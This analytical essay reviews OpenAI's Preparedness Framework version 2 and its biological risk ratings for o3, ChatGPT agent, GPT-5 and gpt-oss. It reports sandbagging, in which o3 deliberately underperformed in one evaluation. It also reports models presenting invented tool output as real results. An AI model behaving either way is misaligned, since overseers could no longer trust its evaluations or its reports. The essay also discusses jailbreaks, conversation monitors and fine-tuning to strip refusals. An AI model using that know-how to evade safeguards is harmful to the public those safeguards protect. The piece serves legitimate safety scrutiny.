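OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is fair for release decisions, since OpenAI could release a model with either rating. thezvi agreed that every decent model would be at least Medium by then, but he was sorry to lose the scale. He had once tentatively rated GPT-4 Turbo 1.7 for CBRN, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical). "Below High" now covers everything from a model no more useful than a textbook to one that is almost High.

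#### High

Version 2 replaces the Beta's limit on post-mitigation scores with a rule that lets OpenAI release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. thezvi called this "a rather large retreat" from OpenAI's commitments, but also said it was not a functional change. The second description seems more accurate, because both versions let OpenAI release a model with dangerous underlying abilities if its protections are good enough.

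OpenAI did change how it checks those protections. The Beta required it to repeat the capability tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed, because a model that refuses most dangerous questions does badly on the tests even if a determined user could get around the refusals. Instead, its staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, what protects against each possibility, how well each protection works, and how much risk remains. To show that misuse is under control, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

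This is a better method because it involves looking for ways past the safeguards. But OpenAI does not specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. thezvi expects such defences to delay misuse and make it harder, but doubts that they would work for a model well above the High threshold.

OpenAI also requires security controls against theft for any High model. For large-scale internal use of models that are High in cybersecurity, it lists safeguards against the model doing harm on its own initiative, but it does not list these for models that are High in biology. thezvi thought a model with dangerous biological abilities should have to meet the same requirements, and it is hard to see why it shouldn't. At the Critical level, OpenAI says its approach will need to deal with both malicious people and misaligned models.

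#### Critical

Version 2 requires safeguards during development. It also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any. The Beta already prohibited work on a Critical model without sufficient safeguards, except for work that improved safety, so the new halt mainly adds a duty to define the standard first.

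thezvi knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at this level, and he asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He also repeated his objection that a pause has to come before a model reaches Critical. As in the Beta, OpenAI partly meets it by covering models that it forecasts will reach the level.

Acting early depends on testing early, and version 2 weakens the commitment to early testing. The Beta called for repeated tests throughout training, but version 2 requires them before deployment. OpenAI commits to testing during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, and it chooses when to test. Version 2 also drops the promise to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release the weights. This matters particularly for the expert route,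 because an expert who trains a model for a particular purpose may get more out of it than someone who merely removes its refusals.

Version 2 also leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion. The Beta had said that qualified, independent third parties would audit the evaluations.

#### Rivals' models and the next revision

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The clause affects only the safeguards. A rival's release cannot lower an OpenAI model's classification from High, because the baseline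 for High is fixed at 2021.

thezvi found the idea reasonable and liked the duty to announce, which he would extend to naming the rival. He worried that two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, and suggested that a trusted third party should make the comparison. He also pointed out that the clause is easy to abuse when the careless competitor is well behind, since its model may add little to the danger. The condition about overall risk should rule that out, but OpenAI is the one that applies it.

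In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The rewrite was still in progress in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 revision. The first Critical rating therefore apparently came before the update, though this did not strictly break a promise because OpenAI had only stated an expectation.

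### The evidence on o3 and o4-mini

The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any tracked area. In the system card for the two models, OpenAI (2025) gave the same reasons it had given for rating o1 Medium: the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but such experts already know a great deal. OpenAI had abolished the Medium level one day before it published the card.

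OpenAI also repeated its warning from the deep research card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It did not explain what a novice still couldn't do with o3's help, and it published no indicative thresholds for the tests. Readers have to infer why OpenAI judged o3 below High from four sets of results.

| Test | o3 and o4-mini | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Helpful-only versions scored above 20% on all five stages | No human score |
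| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Above the human average | 40% for the average human |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | All versions below the experts' consensus, and all but one below the median expert | 54% for the consensus, 42% for the median expert |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Below the experts' consensus, above the 80th-percentile expert | 80% for the consensus, 63% for the 80th percentile |

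OpenAI could no longer learn much from the long-form and virology tests. The helpful-only models could put together information on every stage, and OpenAI again described the long-form test as close to saturation. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the human average in virology. o3 and o4-mini did better than about four in five of the PhD-level experts on tacit knowledge.

That leaves the written version of ProtocolQA, which had also been the best evidence for keeping o1 below High. This time, only the helpful-only o3 with internet access did not score below the median expert. Of the versions tested, it is the closest to what OpenAI is supposed to measure under the framework, the most a capable attacker could get from the model. OpenAI warned that models might have picked up answers from online discussions of the public benchmark. The score may therefore be too high, since an attacker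 with a new problem could not look up the answer this way.

The test also has only 108 questions. The choice of questions alone gives a score near 42% a standard error of about five percentage points, so a narrow gap between o3 and the median expert is weak evidence that either is better. OpenAI cautioned that its confidence intervals could be too narrow on small tests, because they mainly capture how a model's answers vary between attempts.

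The results are consistent with a model close to the threshold, but do not clearly place it on either side. thezvi had called it very unwise to rely only on automated tests anywhere near a borderline. The framework provides for deep dives in such cases, but OpenAI reported none on o3's biological capability. It gave the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute early access for tests that included biology, but published no biological results from either. Red-teamers spent about a thousand hours on biological risk, but OpenAI used their work to test a safeguard.

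Outside evaluators also found reasons for caution about low scores. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that o3 sometimes underperformed deliberately in one of its evaluations, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would encourage this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomy, saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs but said it would not necessarily be visible there. These findings do not show that o3 held back on the biology questions. Version 2 commits OpenAI to correcting for deliberate underperformance, but OpenAI described no such correction to its biology results.

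Because o3 was rated below High, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report. It added protections anyway, including a monitor that reads conversations about biological and chemical risk and can block the model's answers. In a simulation on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe, the monitor missed four. The simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after a block, and OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those. These precautions reduced the harm that a wrong rating could cause, at least through misuse of OpenAI's own services.

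OpenAI added material on o3's reasoning to the web version of the card in April 2026. It left the biological determination as it was.

### Whether "not High" rules out Critical

OpenAI made no separate finding about Critical for o3 or o4-mini. Judging them below High implied that they were also below Critical, but the April 2025 revision of the framework had weakened that inference.

In the Beta, enabling an expert to make a novel threat was High, and enabling an expert to make a highly dangerous one was Critical. A sound judgment that a model was not High therefore also ruled out Critical by the expert route. That no longer follows in Version 2, which has no High condition about experts. A model could in principle help an expert design something highly dangerous and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, and the four tests for o3 were mostly about the kinds of help a novice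 would need.

The inference is still plausible for a general-purpose model like o3, because a model that struggles to correct faulty protocols is unlikely to make the difference for an expert developing a dangerous new agent. But designing an agent and troubleshooting a protocol are different skills, and OpenAI reported no test of o3's ability to design agents. For o1, it had asked specialists to judge 34 scenarios involving novel threats, while the o3 system card reports nothing similar.

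The automation route is easier to rule out by implication, because a model that could carry out the whole process would normally be a great help to a novice with the equipment. Direct evidence is missing here as well. Version 2 lists work with relevant tools among the abilities OpenAI tests in biology, but all four tests in the o3 card are sets of questions. The omission is strange because OpenAI was promoting these models for their tool use, though it seems unlikely that o3 could have run a laboratory by itself.

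### Which ratings the revision changed

thezvi was uneasy that the new rules took effect just before o3 came out. The timing invites the suspicion that OpenAI moved the thresholds to let the model through, but the published evidence gives little support for this. The rating turned on whether o3 could meaningfully help people with basic training. That condition survived the revision, and its baseline became stricter. Deep research, which OpenAI rated Medium under the Beta in February, ran on an early version of o3. The final o3 would probably have got the same rating.

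Only the Beta's condition about experts and novel threats might have changed o3's rating. Under that condition, OpenAI would have had to rate o3 High if the model enabled an expert to develop even a weak new agent, and OpenAI published nothing on whether o3 could. The specialists who tested o1 had rated none of their scenarios High, so there was no particular reason to expect o3 to meet the condition, although o3 was more capable than o1.

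For o1, o3-mini and deep research, the revision changed only the label, from Medium to below High. It had a larger effect on later models. If one of them could guide an untrained person in making a known biological agent, OpenAI could now rate it High, continue developing it, and release it with safeguards. Under the Beta, the same model would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk to High before developing it further and to Medium before releasing it.

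## July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High and tested for Critical

In June 2025, two months after judging o3 below High, OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach that level in biology, and described the safeguards it was building. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. OpenAI was investing in wet lab studies of how novices perform on harmless proxy tasks, but it was already adding protections without waiting for the results.

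OpenAI mentioned two dangers: people with minimal expertise could recreate known threats, and highly skilled people could get help making weapons. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was more worried about known threats. He said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that some successors of o3 would probably reach High, but that "we're not yet in the world" of completely new biological threats. He made this informal judgment about the expert route to Critical a month before OpenAI published its next evidence on the question.

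OpenAI made its first High designation on 17 July, for ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model from the same family as o3. The model combines deep research's ability to do long online research with the ability to use websites through a visual browser, which came from an earlier product, Operator. It can also run code and read a user's files from services such as Google Drive.

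### Small gains on models "on the cusp"

OpenAI said it would treat ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that the model was somewhat better than its predecessors, which were already "on the cusp" of High. OpenAI believed that several recent gains could together take a model across the threshold, even if each looked minor by itself.

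This reasoning suits the fixed 2021 baseline for High, because total progress since 2021 matters more than the latest model's gain. But it depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. OpenAI had been saying since February that its models were on the cusp of reaching it, and *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI never explained how it reached this conclusion or what results would change its mind. OpenAI did not explain this for ChatGPT agent either. ailabwatch also complained that the High threshold does not specify how many novices must succeed, which leaves it unclear what definitive evidence would look like.

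Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes him as saying that he could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". He argued that biology calls for particular caution because materials for biological weapons are easier to obtain than those for nuclear or radiological weapons, so safety depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge, but did not claim that it could replace laboratory skill.

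Later accounts sometimes failed to distinguish between treating a model as High and finding that it is High. In December, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) said that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate" High.

### Test scores that did not settle the question

OpenAI used the same four sets of questions as for o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Human baseline | Comparison with earlier models |
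|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Above 20% on all five stages | None | o3 with browsing also scored above 20% on all five |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the human average | 40% for the average human | No improvement |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Below both expert scores | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus | Highest score of the models tested |
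| Tacit knowledge | Between the two expert scores | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the consensus | All the models tested were in the same range |

ChatGPT agent and o3 are on the same side of every human baseline in the table. OpenAI had judged o3 below High, so a rule based only on these baselines would have put ChatGPT agent below High as well.

The evidence from ProtocolQA had even become slightly weaker by the time OpenAI designated its first High model. In the o3 system card, a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43%, just above the median expert. This was the only result that had put an OpenAI model level with a typical PhD scientist on the test. OpenAI now gave that version a lower score, after doing more to exclude answers that a model might have found online. The helpful-only ChatGPT agent beat the revised score but remained below the median expert.

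The scores support describing ChatGPT agent as an incremental improvement. They are also consistent with the framework, which allows a holistic judgment. OpenAI kept the model below High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3. The gain in biology was also small, but OpenAI treated the model as High there because it believed its models were already close to the threshold.

### SecureBio's assessment

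Some of the better evidence for the designation came from eight members of SecureBio's AI group, who tested a helpful-only version of the model through the ChatGPT website. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from finding and comparing many sources, and roughly as capable on other tasks. They thought its ability to find and compare sources gave it some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

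SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent mostly on "hard" questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and "control" questions, which o3 and other leading models normally answered reliably. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly. If browsing had made ChatGPT agent more knowledgeable in general, it should have solved some of the hard questions.

In virology, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent answered the ten control questions and failed the 15 hard ones, as o3 did. SecureBio also chose ten questions each from its private tests on human pathogens and on molecular biology. During that testing, the model appeared to switch from long sequences of searching, reasoning and running code to answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3. These results are weak evidence of what the full agent could do, and OpenAI does not report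 repeating the tests.

The clearest improvement was on World-Class Biology, a test of expertise that few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depend on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had only o3's average 15% chance on each question, it would get four or more right about one time in 20, so the result is only suggestive. SecureBio also chose the questions to suit a model that can search, so the result is evidence that better searching helps on questions that depend on it, not that the agent reasons better about biology.

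The results on tasks that involve tools were mixed:

- ChatGPT agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a coding task about designing pieces of DNA.
- It was partly successful in a computer-based exercise about acquiring a pathogen, and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models.
- It could not install or run a biological design tool. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's own results, which o3 had also done after similar failures.

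Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of experience with highly pathogenic human viruses, then spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. They found that it cited sources more accurately than its predecessors and made obscure publications easier to access. It could also provide background, experimental design, protocols and practical advice in one interaction, which they considered a clearer path to harm. None of OpenAI's four question sets would measure this convenience, because each question is separate.

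### The seven-expert deep dive

OpenAI also asked seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version. They tried potentially dangerous tasks, rated how well the model did, and estimated how much it would help different kinds of users. Their average rating of its success was about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10, which does not mean that it succeeded at 77% of the tasks.

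The experts rated the model about as highly as a subject-matter expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions. It did worse on tasks that required it to act, such as using biological design tools, and OpenAI thought incomplete answers and technical glitches might be partly responsible.

The experts saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and for researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, whose days of research the model might reduce to minutes. An undergraduate with some background in biology would still need practical skills and critical judgment. The model also made mistakes that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They were most concerned about a resourceful, persistent novice.

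This evidence is useful because it addresses uplift directly, but it is mixed on whether the model reached High. The experts were most confident about uplift for people with more experience than a novice, and they named obstacles that would probably stop many novices. They did not watch any novice use the model. Their answers are consistent with a model close to the High threshold, and a reasonable panel could have decided either way. OpenAI went further than the evidence required when it treated the model as High, a decision that is easier to understand from the expert reports than from the test scores.

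### The search for Critical capabilities

The evidence on Critical was separate and much shorter. As it had for o1, OpenAI hired biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, this time to test whether ChatGPT agent could help with novel threats. The experts designed scenarios, worked through them with a version without safeguards, and rated the trajectories (full records of the interactions) against the framework's risk thresholds.

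The experts rated no trajectory Critical. According to OpenAI, the model could effectively bring together published work on modifying and creating threats. The experts did not find that it gave significant uplift over "existing resources" in designing threats that were novel, feasible and dangerous.

The result is meaningful because the Critical threshold depends on the ability to produce a new design that would work, which is different from the ability to summarise the literature on novel threats. The experts tested for this directly, with a model that was not supposed to refuse. The result explicitly rules out the expert route to Critical, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable for o3.

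However, OpenAI gave less detail than it had for o1, for which it reported 34 scenarios and how many received each rating. It did not publish the number of experts, scenarios or trajectories for ChatGPT agent. The finding of no Critical ratings would mean much more if the campaign had included five hundred trajectories than if it had included five, and OpenAI's description fits either number. OpenAI also did not explain how the experts decided on a rating or handled disagreements.

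OpenAI also did not report the distribution of ratings. It said only that the experts rated no trajectory Critical, so they may have rated some High. The meaning of a High rating in this exercise is unclear, because version 2 of the framework has no High condition for experts or for novel threats.

Other chemical and biological evaluation reports also often gave outsiders too little information to judge their quality. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard proposed in August in response to this problem, sets out 28 criteria for such reports. Security may require some omissions, since describing the scenarios could be dangerous, but the number of trajectories would not help an attacker.

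#### Nothing on the automation route

OpenAI reported no test of whether ChatGPT agent could use tools and equipment to make a biological threat without human intervention. This is a surprising gap for a product meant to act on its own. The o1 system card had at least included a few laboratory-assistant tasks.

The other evidence does count against automation. The model failed to run a design tool that SecureBio gave it, invented the results, and did worse on active tasks than on questions in the expert deep dive. It is very unlikely that a system with these problems could run a whole laboratory process. But some of the failures were technical, and an update can quickly fix those. The design tool failure is also weaker evidence about the expert route, because an expert could install and run the tool themselves.

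### Two standards of proof

OpenAI had no proof that ChatGPT agent was High or Critical. Uncertainty was enough for it to treat the model as High, but it withheld the Critical designation because uplift had not been demonstrated. This difference is clear from the two decisions, though OpenAI did not state it as a rule or defend it in the system card.

OpenAI's framework describes one procedure for the High and Critical levels and does not require different standards of proof. Its statement that any test result is a lower bound on capability also applies to both. Read strictly, that statement would make the Signature Science result a minimum estimate of what an expert could get from the model.

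#### The case for the difference

OpenAI had more evidence that ChatGPT agent might be High than that it might be Critical. Its successive models had been improving, scores were close to those of experts, and specialists saw substantial uplift for people with some experience. The experts who tested for Critical looked for a particular kind of help and found no significant amount of it. Precaution makes more sense for a model that may be just over a threshold than for one that nobody has shown to be near it.

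The consequences also differ. A mistaken High designation costs money and annoys some legitimate users, but a Critical one would have obliged OpenAI to halt development, because it had still not published a safeguard standard for that level. Nobody can rule out that a capable model might help some expert with something new. If that uncertainty were enough for a Critical designation, OpenAI might have to stop work on every advanced model, and it would have a strong incentive to stop looking for Critical capabilities.

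The High safeguards also provide some protection if OpenAI was wrong to rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's filters restrict detailed help with designing or modifying any self-replicating biological agent, known or new, for novices and experts alike.

#### The case against it

The harm at the Critical level could be about a thousand times the minimum for severe harm. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile when the probability of a harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of the precaution. A harm a thousand times larger then justifies the same precaution at a thousandth of the probability. Halting development costs much more than adding filters, but it would have to cost about a thousand times as much to offset the difference in harm, and OpenAI has not published any such comparison.

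OpenAI also had options short of a halt. The Safety Advisory Group could have asked for a larger study of novel design with a comparison group, or a test of laboratory automation, but OpenAI reported neither. Requiring stronger evidence before calling a model Critical is easier to accept when the company is also searching hard for that evidence.

OpenAI did not say whether the "existing resources" used for comparison included earlier AI models such as o3. If they did, the experts could have found no significant uplift from ChatGPT agent even if several generations of models together had helped experts a great deal. OpenAI argued for treating the model as High because small gains add up, and that argument applies to experts as well as novices.

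The High safeguards mainly protect against misuse by users of OpenAI's products. They protect less against an employee with access to a helpful-only version or someone who steals the model, so they only partly substitute for Critical-level protections.

"Not Critical" was probably the right determination for ChatGPT agent. The model was close to o3 in most respects, made expensive mistakes, and struggled with the tools needed for difficult design work. The same standard would be much less reassuring for a model that performed well on those tasks, because a small or unskilled test campaign could also fail to demonstrate uplift.

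### The safeguards that High triggered

For the first time, OpenAI relied on safeguards, as well as the limits of a model's biological abilities, to justify a release under the framework. It started with a threat model that had two main pathways, helping novices with known threats and directly helping experts with known threats. The second doesn't meet the threshold for any level in version 2 of the framework, but outside specialists considered it worrying enough to address before launch. Neither pathway covers experts making novel threats.

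OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes. The model should refuse to give any help with weapons. It should give only general answers on high-risk "dual-use" biology, meaning work that has legitimate purposes but could also help someone create a biological threat. It can discuss low-risk scientific concepts normally.

Two automated systems check all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags biological content for a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also uses automated and human review to find and ban people who seek dangerous help, and may report extreme cases to the police. It planned a trusted access programme to give vetted researchers fuller answers on dual-use topics, while still blocking help with weapons.

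On difficult prompts written by specialists, the model's training alone produced a safe response 88% of the time, compared with 78% for o4-mini. The reasoning monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content in a test set that included attacks that had fooled an earlier version. Both tests used deliberately hard cases, and the layers are supposed to compensate for each other. Still, both results are well short of the "near perfection" that Heidecke told Axios in June OpenAI needed.

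OpenAI answered that a person would need the model's help over weeks or months to cause severe harm, and would have to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 16% chance of escaping the monitor, the chance of five in a row escaping would be about 1 in 9,000. But the attempts are not independent if the person has found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI therefore concentrated on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

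#### How well the safeguards held up

Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions to OpenAI, of which 16 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided the content was acceptable. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, which could become a single point of failure. However, it concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed harder to misuse than comparable models.

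The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to non-public information about the monitor, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would give the institute the updated system for more testing. The testing was useful because it led to these patches, but they do not show how hard it would be to find another attack. On launch day, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also invited researchers to apply for a reward programme. The challenge was to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of the programme's biological and chemical safety questions.

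OpenAI ran a further study with contractors who had scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took two quizzes about creating a biological threat, using ordinary online resources for one and the safeguarded ChatGPT agent for the other, with an hour for each. The average score was 45% without the agent and 51% with it on one subject, and 38% without it and 37% with it on the other.

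The study could reliably detect only a large effect, which OpenAI defined as 0.6 standard deviations. Tests of whether the effect was larger than that gave p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Values so close to 1 are evidence that the true effect was smaller than 0.6, so OpenAI's claim that there was no large effect is sound, but a moderate effect remains possible. The study also doesn't show what novices could do with an unprotected model, or what a persistent novice could learn in several months, so it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT agent was really High.

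OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after release. It considered the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized" because such discoveries would be difficult, it might ban users who tried, and it expected to respond quickly. The framework sets no numerical standard for this judgment, a gap ailabwatch had already criticised. OpenAI described its security against theft only briefly and did not say explicitly whether the controls met the framework's High standard.

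In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Teran called OpenAI's decision to treat the agent as High before it had proof a model for other developers. She also praised the detailed system card and the amount of outside red-teaming. But she thought the real test would be how the protections performed in use. She asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for fuller access, and how quickly it could detect and stop a malicious user.

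## August 2025: GPT-5 and the open-weight models

On 5 August 2025, about three weeks after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, having concluded that the larger model was below High in biology and chemistry. On 7 August it released GPT-5 and treated the system's main reasoning model as High.

### The GPT-5 designation

GPT-5 is a group of models with a router that sends each question to a fast model, gpt-5-main, or a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the High designation to gpt-5-thinking and to gpt-5-thinking-pro, which is the same model with extra computing power to work on a question several times in parallel. OpenAI applied the same safeguards to a smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, but did not say that it treated that model as High. The system card does not mention gpt-5-main or the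 smallest reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, in connection with the High designation or the safeguards.

As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the High threshold. For ChatGPT agent, its main argument was that several small gains might already have taken the model across the threshold. This time, it said that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" and that the designation was mainly to prepare the organisation for future updates to the model. A company that expects to cross a threshold soon has good reason to start running its safeguards early, so the designation is weak evidence about what gpt-5-thinking itself could do.

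The test scores had barely moved since o3.

| Test | Result for gpt-5-thinking | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | Helpful-only version could put together information on all five stages | About 20% for experts |
| Virology troubleshooting, in a harder version with several correct answers | Above the median expert | 22.1% for the median expert |
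| ProtocolQA, written answers | Below both expert scores | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus |
| Tacit knowledge | Between the two expert scores | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the consensus |
| TroubleshootingBench | One percentage point above o3 | 36.4% for the 80th-percentile expert |

ChatGPT agent still had the best ProtocolQA score, and o3 still did best on tacit knowledge. The 20% figure for the long-form questions comes from OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as an approximate expert baseline. OpenAI had been comparing models with that figure since January without explaining it.

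### TroubleshootingBench

TroubleshootingBench was new that week. OpenAI developed it after outside reviewers of gpt-oss asked for a test like ProtocolQA with answers that models could not have found online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down more than 100 laboratory protocols they had used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. For each protocol they wrote three questions, each describing a failed result that the model has to trace back to a mistake. After a review, OpenAI kept 52 protocols, with 156 questions.

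Twelve independent PhD scientists took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With only 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so a slightly different group could easily have produced a different threshold.

The test was also small. According to Wallace and colleagues, the experts and the models answered only 52 questions, one per protocol. With that many questions, a score near 36% has a standard error of almost seven points from the choice of questions alone, so gpt-5-thinking's one-point lead over o3 is very weak evidence that it performs better. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, o3 was below the threshold. If o3's score was the same in both cards, gpt-5-thinking was at most about a point above the threshold.

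### SecureBio's results for GPT-5

SecureBio also found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3. It ran each of its tests ten times, and the table gives the average scores.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | Helpful-only version | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
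| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | None given |

The models' lead over the experts on these tests is impressive because each expert answered questions selected to suit them. But every model still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA.

The helpful-only version did clearly worse than the ordinary one on human pathogens. o3 showed a similar drop, from 58.3% for the ordinary version to 46.0% for the helpful-only one. SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these tests, so refusals could have lowered the ordinary versions' scores only slightly. Removing refusals may have slightly damaged the models' knowledge. If so, tests that rely on helpful-only versions underestimate what the models can do.

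### Whether any GPT-5 test addressed Critical

OpenAI did not label any of GPT-5's biology tests as a test for Critical. The five sets of questions measure knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI did not report an exercise like the one in July, in which specialists tried to get ChatGPT agent to help with novel threats. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities, but OpenAI did not publish their findings on those capabilities.

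Four of SecureBio's tasks came closest. The ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused all of them, so only the helpful-only version has scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- On a task about designing pieces of DNA, it scored 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the helpful-only o3.
- On a harder version of that task, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.49 for o3.
- On a long design task in virology, it scored 0.83, the same as o3.
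- On a task about automating a routine procedure with a laboratory robot, it scored 0.15. o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22.

The design tasks measure a technical skill that an expert developing a new threat might need. As OpenAI describes them, the tasks don't measure whether the result would be new or highly dangerous, and the expert route to Critical requires both.

The robot task is the most direct evidence on the automation route since the laboratory-assistant tasks OpenAI gave o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI took the score to mean "partial but incomplete" support for automation. The model mostly failed at this one routine procedure, which is evidence against gpt-5-thinking being able to make a biological threat without human intervention. But the human baseline was almost as low, so the poor score may partly reflect the task's difficulty.

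OpenAI therefore ruled out Critical for GPT-5 only by implication. The best argument it could have made is that specialists had found no Critical capability in ChatGPT agent a month earlier, and gpt-5-thinking was about as good at biology as OpenAI's previous models. That argument is reasonable and its conclusion was probably right, but the evidence that the models were similar comes mostly from tests of skills other than designing new threats. A model could get better at designing new threats without getting better at troubleshooting protocols.

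METR, which tested GPT-5 for dangerous autonomy, noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it got access, because such risks also arise from internal use and theft of the weights. The same point applies to the Critical tier in biology, since the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

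OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under a licence that lets anyone modify them, and the smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could train the models further to stop them refusing harmful requests or to make them better at causing harm. OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access. Testing only the released versions would therefore have provided poor evidence about the risk.

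Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the release. They imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero while keeping its general abilities. They also trained it on biology with a web browser, and added data on finding errors in protocols, where it was furthest behind human experts.

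They compared the result with a helpful-only o3 and with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions | Lower | No clear difference |
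| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | About the same | 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability. It answered written questions about biological threats well but scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and below the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI added that a model unable to process images would be less useful in a laboratory.

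This is stronger evidence than a test of the ordinary model, because OpenAI used its own best training methods and few attackers could do better. Wallace and colleagues still thought they might have underestimated the worst case, because their training dataset was fairly small and they gave the model only basic tools.

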